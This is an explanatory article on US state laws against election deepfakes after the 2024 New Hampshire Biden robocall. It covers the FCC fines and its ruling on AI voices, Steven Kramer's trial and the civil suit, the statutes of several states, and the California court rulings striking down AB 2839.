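# State laws on AI deepfakes in elections after the 2024 Biden robocall

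## The New Hampshire robocall and the federal rules on AI voices

An election deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) or other digital tools, that falsely shows a person saying or doing something and bears on an election. In the United States, the states have done most of the lawmaking on the subject. Some have passed prohibitions, which ban certain election deepfakes, usually for a set period before an election. Others have passed disclosure laws, which allow an election deepfake if it carries a prescribed label. Many of the statutes call what they cover "materially deceptive media", and each defines the phrase differently. Five states had election deepfake laws when 2024 began. Over the next two years, about twenty states passed such laws, and speakers and online platforms sued in federal court to block several of them.

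Much of that lawmaking followed an automated call that thousands of New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, imitating President Joe Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, broadcasting and cable, later fined the man responsible, using a dictionary definition of a deepfake as an image or recording "convincingly altered and manipulated" to misrepresent what someone did or said. That definition does not mention AI, elections or harm, so legislators who want an election law have to add those limits.

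### The call

The calls went out on the evening of Sunday, January 21, two days before the state's presidential primary. The voice used one of Biden's favorite words, "malarkey", and urged listeners to "save your vote for the November election". It said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. In fact, people who vote in the primary can also vote in November.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the weekend of the robocall from emails and subpoenaed records. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and emailed it on Saturday at 8:57 a.m. to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician ran it through ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the $150 bill. Kramer then gave the audio and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a firm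 that sells automated calls. The firm used the equipment of a sister company, Life Corporation, and had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m. on Sunday. Lingo Telecom was the first carrier to put some of them onto the telephone network.

Kramer also chose the number that appeared on voters' screens. The League of Women Voters' account of the case identifies it as belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. She was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden, who was not on the ballot. Kramer found the number in federal campaign filings and told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local call. Sullivan got a string of calls from confused strangers during dinner that evening and reported the matter to the state attorney general the next morning.

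Kramer said he wanted to alarm people. He testified at his trial that campaigns kept calling him about AI, that the lack of rules worried him, and that he had made it his New Year's resolution to act. "This is going to be my one good deed this year," he recalled thinking (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). His conduct at the time doesn't fit this explanation well. On the Monday, he texted the magician a news story about the calls and wrote "shhhhhhh". He came forward only in late February, three days after the magician had told the press who ordered the recording. Kramer had also been working for Dean Phillips, the congressman running against Biden, but the law firm Perkins Coie notes that he admitted acting without his client's knowledge.

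### Two fines, a trial and a lawsuit

The authorities and the League used half a dozen laws against Kramer and the companies. None of them was a law about AI.

The FCC relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which prohibits transmitting misleading caller-ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The commission acknowledged that a violation does not depend on the content of the call, and it treated the cloned voice as further evidence of Kramer's intent. Had Kramer sent the same recording from his own number, the act would not have applied. Fortune (2024) reported that the fine was nevertheless the first the FCC had proposed in a case involving generative AI. To set the amount, staff checked a sample of 3,000 calls. The commission applied its usual $1,000 per spoofed call, then doubled it because the conduct was intentional, egregious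 and harmful, for a total of $6 million. It finalized the fine in September 2024, with one commissioner dissenting.

Kramer has refused to pay, and a later Supreme Court decision shows that the FCC cannot force him to on its own. In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided 8–1 in June 2026, the Court upheld the commission's system of fines because an FCC fine does not bind anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that to collect a fine, the Justice Department must sue within five years of the order and win before a jury that owes the FCC's findings no deference. Until it wins, no interest accrues and nonpayment carries no penalty. The department has until September 2029 to sue Kramer. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) notes that if the department declines to sue, the fine is effectively unenforceable.

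Lingo Telecom was an easier target because a carrier needs the FCC's goodwill. Carriers must digitally sign calls to vouch for the caller's right to use the number shown. The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million for breaking these authentication rules. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million and promised to check its customers more carefully.

New Hampshire prosecuted Steven Kramer under its existing criminal law. In *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), the New Hampshire Department of Justice announced indictments for felony voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanor. Kramer initially faced 26 counts, according to the Georgetown Free Speech Project, and 22 at trial. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison. Kramer admitted ordering the calls, but his lawyers argued that the offenses did not cover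 them. The national party had stripped New Hampshire of its early place in the calendar, and the lawyers called the primary a meaningless straw poll to which the suppression law did not apply. Against the impersonation charges, they pointed out that the recording never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate in that primary. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Juries give no reasons, but the defense had found real gaps between the existing offenses and the new conduct. By then the legislature had already passed new statutes in response to the calls.

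The private suit went better for the people who brought it. The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued in March 2024 under four statutes:

- section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids attempts to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters;
- the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice;
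- a New Hampshire law under which a recorded political message must identify its sponsor;
- a New Hampshire law against misrepresenting where a political call comes from.

The judge denied the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the defendants while the case went on. Lingo left the case by agreement in March 2025. Two months later, as the League announced in *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025), the court approved a consent judgment with Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, which agreed to a compliance plan.

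Kramer never appeared in the civil case. In the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc calculated the damages he owed. Each voter was due $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the two state laws, and Saint-Marc tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. His acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and a civil plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. The court entered judgment on November 21, 2025, with a permanent nationwide injunction. Among other things, it bars Kramer from using autodialed election calls with a recording doctored, without a person's consent, to make it seem that they said something they did not. This wording closely follows the dictionary definition of a deepfake and is the closest thing to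 an AI rule to come out of the affair, but it applies only to Kramer.

The League called the judgment a "critical precedent", which overstates its weight. It was a default judgment, so the court took the plaintiffs' facts as true and nobody argued the other side. Courts disagree about whether private parties can sue under section 11(b). The Justice Department had supported the League on that point in 2024, but Saint-Marc assumed that they can without deciding the question. All three voters had also recognized the call as a fake and voted anyway. Kramer told reporters that he would not pay them either and that a jury had already cleared him, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

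### What the FCC decided about cloned voices

On February 8, 2024, eighteen days after the calls, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how it reads an existing law. The ruling puts AI voices under restrictions that Congress wrote in 1991. The FCC announced it under the headline "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", but lawyers writing on JD Supra pointed out that the ruling is narrower than that.

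Those restrictions depend on the kind of line. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* bars calls in "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to mobile phones, emergency lines and hospital rooms, except in an emergency or with the prior express consent of the person called. A similar ban covers home lines, but Congress let the FCC exempt calls to those lines with no commercial purpose. A person who receives an illegal call can sue for $500 or the actual loss, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the sum for a knowing violation.

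Congress did not define "artificial" in the TCPA. The FCC reasoned in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. It cited a federal appeals court that had described an artificial voice in much the same way a year earlier. It also said that a company cannot avoid the TCPA by claiming that its software is as good as a live agent. No commenter opposed these conclusions.

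A caller who uses an AI voice needs the recipient's prior express consent, unless an exemption applies. The consent must be in writing if the call contains advertising or telemarketing. The message must open by stating who is responsible for it, and a telemarketing message must also offer a way to stop further calls.

The ruling changed little for the Biden call, because the message was a recording and the TCPA already covered prerecorded voices, whether a person or a machine produced them. The ruling matters more for software that talks with voters live, without prerecorded messages. It may also carry less weight than it did in 2024. Morgan Lewis describes how recent Supreme Court decisions have eroded the deference that courts once gave to the FCC's interpretations, so a judge can now decide independently what "artificial" means. This part of the ruling will probably stand, since a court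 of appeals had reached the same reading on its own.

Many political calls remain lawful. The FCC advises campaigns that robocalls to mobile phones generally need prior consent, but that they can make up to three political robocalls to a landline in any 30 days without it. Venable's *New FCC Robocall Rules for Nonprofit and Political Calls Begin July 20* (2023) adds that the caller must let people opt out. The exemption depends on the type of line and the purpose of the call, and does not require the message to be honest. A campaign that identifies itself properly can therefore use a cloned voice in robocalls to landlines without prior consent. Other laws, such as those on voter intimidation, would still apply to what the voice says.

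The ruling has no force outside the telephone network. It does not cover a fake video on social media, a doctored photograph in a mailer or a television commercial. Text messages are partly covered, because the TCPA restricts texts from automatic dialing systems. But the statute's definition includes only systems that can generate random or sequential numbers, and a text with a fake picture contains no artificial voice for the ruling to cover.

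### Room for state law

Preemption is the rule that a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts also find preemption where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Sometimes Congress instead writes a clause that protects state law.

The TCPA has such a clause, which Duke University (2021) reproduces in a survey of preemption provisions. Under the clause, the section does not preempt state laws that impose "more restrictive intrastate requirements" on certain practices, including artificial or prerecorded voice messages, or that prohibit those practices. At least under the TCPA, a state may therefore go further than the FCC and ban cloned voices in political robocalls.

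The word "intrastate" left room for dispute because many political calls cross state lines. Indiana's robocall law had no exemption for political messages, and a veterans' group that wanted to call Indiana voters from outside the state argued that the TCPA preempted it. The Seventh Circuit rejected that argument in *Patriotic Veterans* (2013).

The protective clause does not list caller ID, however. Mississippi had banned spoofing more broadly than Congress did, including spoofing with no intent to defraud or harm. In *Teltech Systems, Incorporated v. Phil Bryant* (2012), another federal appeals court held that federal law preempted the Mississippi statute, because Congress had meant to allow harmless spoofing. A state law aimed at the fake voice in calls like the Biden robocall is therefore more likely to survive preemption than a broad ban on false numbers, but it must still satisfy the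 First Amendment.

### Political ads on television and radio

In 2024 the FCC also tried to extend disclosure beyond the telephone. Jessica Rosenworcel, then its chairwoman, described two proposals in a statement attached to the Kramer fine. One would have required callers to disclose at the start of a call that a voice was AI-generated. The commission published it in September as a proposed rule, also titled *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024).

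The other concerned political advertising, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024) discussed it alongside the proposed Kramer fine. Stations would have had to ask whether an ad contained AI-generated material and, if it did, disclose this on air and in their public files on political advertising. The proposal would not have banned any ads. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, objected that the same ad would carry a government label on broadcast television but not on a streaming service.

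Perkins Coie noted that the advertising disclosure proposal was still pending in the autumn of 2024. Trump then won the presidency and made Carr chairman of the FCC, and the proposal lost its sponsor when Rosenworcel left. Insurance Journal reported in December 2025 that the agency had been developing AI rules at the time of the election and had since shown signs of moving toward looser regulation.

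An older federal rule has had more influence on the state laws. Under section 315 of the Communications Act, a station that lets a legally qualified candidate use its airtime may not censor the broadcast. Another provision requires commercial stations to give candidates for federal office reasonable access. A station therefore cannot refuse a federal candidate's ad because it is false, or cut the false part. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that a station is not liable for defamation in a candidate's broadcast, because the law bars the station from removing it.

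If a state law punished stations for airing a deepfake in a candidate's ad, they would break federal law by pulling the ad and state law by running it. Many states avoid this conflict by exempting broadcasters, though some do so only under certain conditions. The federal rule is narrower than the exemptions sometimes suggest. It protects only candidates' own appearances, so a station can still reject an ad from a political action committee or another outside group. It does not apply to websites or social networks.

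### Federal moves against state AI laws

Since 2025, the pressure on state AI laws has come from Congress and the White House. House Republicans added a clause to that year's tax bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it. When the idea was revived in November, 36 state attorneys general, including New Hampshire's, wrote to Congress to oppose it.

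Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directs the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the secretary of commerce to list state laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The FCC's chairman must open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. The order also calls for a bill that would preempt state AI laws but leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states.

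The order doesn't name election deepfakes as a target or as one of those exceptions. Most of it concerns companies that build AI models, while election deepfake laws mainly regulate people who publish a particular video or recording. The part most likely to apply to these laws is an instruction to identify state laws that compel AI developers or "deployers" to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A law that requires a campaign to label its AI-made ad might fit that description if a campaign counts as a deployer.

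The order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. The administration needs an act of Congress, a court ruling, or an agency rule that rests on power Congress has already granted. An FCC rule on AI models would strain the agency's authority, because its statutes concern telephones, broadcasting and cable. Courts no longer defer to the FCC's reading of the TCPA, and they would not defer to it on this either.

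## What the states enacted in 2024 and 2025

The states have kept legislating despite the federal pressure. By October 2026, 31 of them had passed an election deepfake law.

| Year | States passing their first election deepfake law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | California, Texas | 2 |
| 2023 | Michigan, Minnesota, Washington | 5 |
| 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin | 20 |
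| 2025 | Kentucky, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Rhode Island, South Dakota | 26 |
| 2026 | Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee, Vermont | 31 |

The table follows Public Citizen's *Tracker*, which the consumer advocacy group updated on October 21, 2026, but leaves out two states the tracker includes. Massachusetts passed a law in November 2024 that expired the following February. Pennsylvania's July 2025 act is a general law against digital forgery, and only one chamber of the state's legislature has passed a bill specifically on election deepfakes. Including both states brings the total to 33.

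Those two states account for much of the disagreement among published totals. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 28 states in July 2025, two more than the table. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* repeated the figure in January 2026, with a footnote about the expired Massachusetts law. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 in June 2026, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists 31 states, but it includes laws that courts have blocked, so the number of enforceable laws is smaller.

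Of the first twenty states to enact laws on election deepfakes, Democrats controlled ten and Republicans eight, with power split in Arizona and Wisconsin, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In 13 of the twenty, more than 90% of legislators voted in favor.

### How much the robocall mattered

Several of the states' election deepfake bills were written before the Biden robocall of January 21, 2024. Wisconsin legislators introduced theirs on November 9, 2023 (Wisconsin Legislature, *Assembly Bill 664*, 2023). New Hampshire passed two laws in 2024, HB 1596 and HB 1432, and both began as bills before the robocall. The draft of HB 1432 dates from December 6, 2023 (New Hampshire Liberty Alliance, *Bill Text*, 2023). Larkin (2025), in *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, calls the robocall a catalyst for many states, including New Hampshire. It may have helped these bills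 pass, but it did not prompt anyone to write them.

None of the 2024 and 2025 acts described below contains findings or mentions the robocall, and their sponsors gave broader reasons. Angela Brennan, the Democrat who introduced New Hampshire's HB 1596, said that deepfake tools had become easier to get and that voters needed to know what was real. NHPR's *New Hampshire law requires more transparency in AI-generated political ads* mentions the robocall as background supplied by the reporter. In *Rep. Neylon’s Bill on Campaign Ads with Artificial Intelligence Signed into Law*, Neylon, the Republican who sponsored Wisconsin's act, spoke of voters who had grown suspicious of the electoral system.

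The best evidence that the Biden robocall influenced state legislators is a remark by Megan Bellamy of the Voting Rights Lab, an advocacy group that tracks election bills. In New Hampshire Bulletin's *States rush to combat AI threat to elections* (2024), she said legislators were "working off of examples that they've already seen", citing the Biden call and a fake recording of a Slovak politician discussing how to rig an election.

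### What goes into a statute

The laws vary considerably, but their drafters had to decide the same few points. Larkin compared 18 of the laws as they stood in January 2025.

Most of the laws cover images, audio and video. Wisconsin and Idaho leave out still images, and Texas covers only video. Some laws apply to any digital fake, while others apply only to fakes made with AI, so a campaign can doctor a recording without AI and publish it unlabeled under those laws.

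In 13 of the 18 states, the law applies only to content realistic enough to mislead a reasonable person, which also protects obvious jokes. Without this test, a law can require a label on AI-generated scenery as well as on a forged confession.

The state of mind these laws require ranges from intent to injure a candidate or sway an election down to negligence, meaning the person should have known the content was fake. An intent requirement protects people who share a fake in good faith. It also allows a defendant like Steven Kramer, who said he wanted to warn the public about AI, to argue that he lacked the required intent.

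Ballotpedia found that 18 of the 28 states on its list apply their laws only during a set period near an election. The period is usually 90 days, but it is 30 days in Texas and 120 in California. Colorado's starts 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election.

Eighteen of the first twenty states to regulate election deepfakes made disclosure the main rule. Some prescribe the exact wording of the disclosure, while others specify only what it must convey. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to include the disclosure, the name of the AI tool and the time of creation. In several states, having labeled the deepfake is an affirmative defense, so the defendant has to raise it and usually prove it. The line between disclosure laws and bans is not always clear. For example, MultiState lists Oregon among the outright bans, while NCSL counts it as a disclosure state.

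The exemptions usually cover four groups:

- satire and parody;
- news reports that show a fake while making clear that it may not be authentic;
- broadcasters paid to run an ad, partly because federal law bars them from censoring candidates;
- online platforms, which Section 230, a federal provision, already shields from liability for what their users post.

The person depicted can usually ask a court to stop the distribution, a remedy Larkin found in 14 of the 18 states. Some laws also let an attorney general or another official do so. According to the R Street Institute, 13 of the first 20 states relied on civil penalties alone, two on criminal penalties alone and five on both. Utah caps its civil penalty at $1,000 and Oregon at $10,000. In Alabama, a first offense is a misdemeanor and a second within five years is a felony. Larkin found no apparent prosecutions during the 2024 elections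 and called the laws "largely symbolic".

### New Hampshire's two laws

HB 1596 is a typical disclosure law. Under the text in AGORA's *New Hampshire HB 1596 (AI Usage in Political Advertising)* (2024), nobody may distribute a message made with AI within 90 days of an election if they know, or should know, that it is a deepfake of a "candidate, election official, or party on the state or local ballot", unless it carries a label. The label must disclose that AI manipulated or generated the content and that the speech or conduct shown did not occur. In a video, it must stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text. In an audio recording, it must be spoken at the beginning and the end, and every two minutes if the recording is longer than two minutes.

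The act sets no fine. Only a candidate or election official depicted in the deepfake can sue, and they can seek an order against publication and damages from the sponsor. The court can order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees.

New Hampshire's final law bans only messages created with AI, although New Hampshire Bulletin reported in April 2024 that the bill would apply to any manipulated image, whether or not AI was involved. The law still defines "synthetic media" to include images manipulated without AI, but the ban doesn't use that term. Half of the House Election Law Committee had opposed the bill, and critics warned that candidates would censor themselves.

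HB 1432 is a criminal law with no connection to elections. The version in AGORA's *New Hampshire HB 1432 (Deepfakes)* (2024) makes it a class B felony to knowingly create or distribute a deepfake of an identifiable person to embarrass, harass, entrap, defame or extort them, or otherwise harm their finances or reputation. The victim can also sue for damages. The law applies at any time of year, and labeling a deepfake is not a defense for the person who made it. The state also refuses to register lobbyists whom a court has convicted or found liable over a deepfake related to their lobbying. The law took effect on January 1, 2025.

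### Wisconsin, Texas, Mississippi and South Dakota

Wisconsin regulates AI in political advertising whether or not it deceives anyone. *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (Wisconsin Legislature, 2024) requires a covered audio ad to begin and end with the words "Contains content generated by AI." A video must show a similar notice during each part that generative AI substantially produced. The law applies year-round and does not exempt satire. An intentional violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000, but broadcasters and other carriers are not liable. The state Ethics Commission investigates violations, according to Hurley's memo to the legislature, *Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence Used in Political Advertising* (2024).

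Wisconsin's AI provision applies to political committees. The official analysis that the Legislature published with the original bill lists political action committees, parties and independent expenditure committees as well as candidates' own committees. New Hampshire Bulletin therefore overstated the law's limits when it reported that the law covered only campaigns and not outside groups. The provision does leave out people and companies that are not committees. An older paragraph of the state's campaign finance code requires them to name themselves if they spend more than $2,500 on an ad urging a vote for or against a candidate, but the AI provision does not refer to that paragraph.

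Texas has the shortest of these laws. *S.B. No. 751* (Texas Legislature, 2019) makes it an offense to create a "deep fake video" and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must be intended to deceive and must appear to show a real person doing something that never happened. The law has no exemptions, and labeling the video is not a defense, though a label might help show that the maker did not mean to deceive. The maximum sentence is a year in jail. The House approved the bill 141 to 3, and no senator opposed it.

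The same section of the Texas code has an older provision that makes it an offense to misrepresent the source of a campaign message, and it requires the same intent. TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024) pointed out that a court had held the older provision unconstitutional, which is a poor sign for the deepfake ban.

Mississippi's *Senate Bill 2577* (2024) makes it a crime to knowingly spread a realistic fake within 90 days of an election, without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate, influence the result or deter anyone from voting. The usual maximum penalty is one year in prison and a $5,000 fine. It rises to five years and $10,000 if the aim was to deter voting or cause violence, or for a repeat offense within five years. A clear disclosure displayed throughout the material is a defense. Prosecutors, the depicted person, and any injured candidate or political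 party can seek a court order, including one to take the material down.

South Dakota's *Senate Bill 164* (2025), drafted when legislators had other states' laws to work from, covers images, audio and video within 90 days of an election. It uses a reasonable-person test, exempts satire and applies only when the intent is to injure a candidate. A violation is a misdemeanor. A candidate or the depicted person can also sue for damages, but must prove knowing use by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The act makes the lack of a label part of the offense but also makes a label an affirmative defense, so it is unclear which side must prove whether the material was labeled.

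### The robocall under these laws

Of these laws, only the Texas ban existed when the robocall went out. Suppose they had all been in force and the same calls had reached voters in each of these states two days before a presidential primary, with Biden again running only as a write-in.

| Statute | Covers audio | Covers a consultant acting alone | Covers a candidate not printed on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
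| New Hampshire HB 1596 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| New Hampshire HB 1432 | Yes | Yes, if the purpose was to harm Biden | Yes |
| Wisconsin AB 664 | Yes | No | Yes, but perhaps not in a federal race |
| Texas SB 751 | No | Yes | Yes |

HB 1596 covers audio and applies to any "person", so it would not matter that Kramer acted without his client's knowledge. But the phrase "on the state or local ballot" is ambiguous. If it limits "candidate" as well as "party", the law would not have protected Biden, whose name was not on the ballot. If it limits only "party", a court would still have to decide whether Biden was a candidate in the primary, which Kramer's lawyers denied at his trial. The legislature passed the act months after the call, but its wording still allows that argument. Even on the broadest reading, only Biden could have sued under the act, not the voters or the woman whose number appeared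 on their screens.

HB 1432 protects any identifiable person, so it doesn't matter whether Biden was on the ballot. But Kramer wanted people to stay home or, by his own account, to worry about AI, and neither is among the purposes the statute lists. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that Kramer also meant to damage Biden's reputation, for instance by making it seem that the president was telling supporters not to vote.

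Wisconsin requires labels on audio, and the Biden robocall had none. But Kramer was not a committee and was not spending a committee's money, so the requirement would probably not apply to him. Biden's absence from the ballot would not matter in itself, but the office he was seeking might, because the state's campaign finance law defines a candidate as someone seeking state or local office. To apply the act, the Ethics Commission would therefore have to treat the call as "issue advocacy", which the act defines as information about political or social issues meant to influence an election.

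The Texas law would not cover the robocall because it applies only to videos. If Kramer had put the cloned voice over moving pictures of Biden, the law's other requirements would mostly be met. It applies to anyone, and the person shown need not be a candidate. But the offender must both create the video and cause its publication, and Kramer paid someone else to make the recording. Prosecutors would have to argue that commissioning a fake counts as creating it.

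Of the laws described here, Mississippi's fits the robocall best. It covers audio, federal candidates, and anyone who contracts to spread a fake, and its heaviest sentence is for people who intend to deter voting. South Dakota's fits less well because Kramer could say he did not intend to injure any candidate.

### Vetoes in Louisiana and Virginia

Governors stopped bills in two states. Louisiana's legislature passed two bills in May 2024, and Governor Jeff Landry, a Republican, vetoed both in June. According to the R Street Institute, Landry objected in his veto message that the bills would restrict political speech and violate the First Amendment. No other governor vetoed such a bill that year. Louisiana enacted a disclosure law two years later.

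Virginia's legislature passed two bills in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed them in March. Another bill passed both chambers in 2026 but failed that March, according to Public Citizen.

### Experiments on labels

Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that labels give viewers useful information. The evidence for this is thin, and some of it concerns social media posts and headlines rather than campaign ads. The Kansas Press Association article describes a 2025 study that tested warnings on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. People who saw a warning were less likely to believe the post's claim. But a notice saying only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise respond to the post.

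New Hampshire's label tells viewers that the speech or conduct did not occur. Wisconsin's and South Dakota's labels disclose only that AI was involved, a kind of warning that did little to discourage sharing in those experiments. Another study in the same article found that people rated headlines as less accurate when they had an AI label, so a label can also make people doubt something true.

Labels may also hurt the campaigns that use them. *Deepfakes in Elections*, a 2025 NCSL briefing for Vermont legislators by Underhill and Kuckuk, raised this possibility and said that the research is unclear on whether labels work and that their effects are small and depend on the wording. It referred legislators to a report by New York University's Center on Technology Policy. If labels do reduce support for a campaign, they hurt those who comply, including a Wisconsin candidate who used AI only to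 generate a background, while someone who ignores the law and sends out an anonymous fake loses nothing unless the authorities find them.

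## The California laws in court

On September 17, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills on election deepfakes. AB 2839 made people liable for distributing election deepfakes. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label them. AB 2355 required political committees to label ads that AI had generated or substantially altered. Within a year, a federal judge in Sacramento had ruled against the first two. The plaintiffs in those cases did not challenge AB 2355.

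California's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) prohibited people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive content" about a candidate in the 120 days before an election if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The term meant audio or visual media digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. The act also covered fakes of officials and voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in the result, and this part of the ban continued for 60 days after the election. The ban applied only to distributors who acted with malice, meaning that they knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Labeling a fake exempted it only if it was satire or if candidates had published it about themselves.

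AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), these platforms had to give Californians an easy way to report election deepfakes, respond to each report within 36 hours, and remove or label any fake that met the statute's tests within 72 hours of the report. If a platform refused, candidates, officials and government lawyers could ask a court to order the removal or label, but a user whose post the platform removed by mistake had no such remedy.

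### A parody of Kamala Harris

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political humor online as "Mr. Reagan", published a mock Kamala Harris campaign ad with the word "parody" in its title. In the ad, an imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video on X, where his post drew more than 100 million views. Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal, and in September he announced that he had signed a bill to outlaw it. Kohls sued the same day over both AB 2839 and AB 2655, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

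Some of this legislation predates the video. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) cites a version of AB 2655 dated February 14, 2024, about three weeks after the New Hampshire robocall and five months before the Harris parody. But Newsom's remarks helped Kohls show that he had reason to fear the new laws.

Others filed their own suits, including the Babylon Bee, a satirical website; Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humor; and two platforms, X and the video site Rumble. The court combined the cases. Judge John Mendez, who sits on the federal trial court in Sacramento, ruled on AB 2839 twice. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), issued on October 2, 2024, blocked most of the act while the case continued. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), issued on August 29, 2025, he ruled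 for Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert without a trial and granted a permanent injunction.

### When a state can punish a lie

Courts presume that a law restricting speech because of its content is unconstitutional. To survive, the law must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive means of serving it.

States have more freedom to regulate a few traditional categories of speech, including defamation and fraud. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A public official who sues for defamation must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Fraud generally requires that somebody relied on a lie and suffered a loss.

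Falsehood alone does not put speech in one of these categories. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have received military medals. The justices left room for laws against lies that cause a "legally cognizable harm", such as lying to a government official about official business or impersonating one. Much of the argument over AB 2839 was about whether deceiving voters causes such a harm.

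### California's defense

California argued that *Alvarez* did not protect fakes meant to manipulate how people vote, because they cause a real injury. AB 2839 applied only to content that passed for a real recording, and only when the distributor acted with malice, the same standard that applies when a public official sues for defamation.

The state also offered expert evidence that the law was necessary. Its expert described how deepfakes can change voters' behavior and confuse some people into not voting. A fake video of an official casting doubt on the results could also make people distrust an honest election. The expert said corrections would come too late because political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract them.

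California had another argument against the plaintiffs' facial challenge, a request to hold the whole law invalid. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had told judges to compare a law's unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones before granting such a request. AB 2839 clearly had some constitutional applications, since some of the fakes it covered would be defamatory or fraudulent.

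The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting the state, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness. Those laws fit deepfakes better than defamation law does, because a cloned voice takes something from the person imitated even if the words don't damage their reputation. But EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws.

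### Why Mendez struck down AB 2839

Mendez held that the act regulated content because it singled out certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots, and allowed or forbade speech about them depending on whether it was true. In 2025 he added that the act discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that could hurt a candidate or weaken confidence in an election, but not fakes that made a candidate look better or an election more trustworthy. It also favored some speakers, because candidates could use labeled fakes of themselves and broadcasters had exemptions that Kohls did not.

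Mendez's finding of viewpoint discrimination helped the plaintiffs overcome *Moody*. In 2024 he had compared the act's applications and found far more unconstitutional ones than legitimate ones. In 2025 he held that valid applications cannot save a law that discriminates by viewpoint on its face, though he thought the comparison would still favor the plaintiffs.

Mendez also rejected the analogies to defamation and fraud. AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm, which could be to a candidate's "electoral prospects" instead of their reputation. Nobody had to rely on the fake or suffer an injury. He thought the most significant difference was that anyone who received a fake could sue for damages, even from someone who had only republished it, whereas defamation law gives the right to sue to the person defamed. He warned that this would invite malicious lawsuits and let almost anyone act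 as a "censorship czar".

California did persuade the judge that it had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The state's expert evidence supported this conclusion. The judge also cited the Biden robocall, which the state's legislative findings had mentioned, as a deepfake that had deceived voters and impaired a free and fair election. However, the voters who sued over the call in New Hampshire had not been fooled by it.

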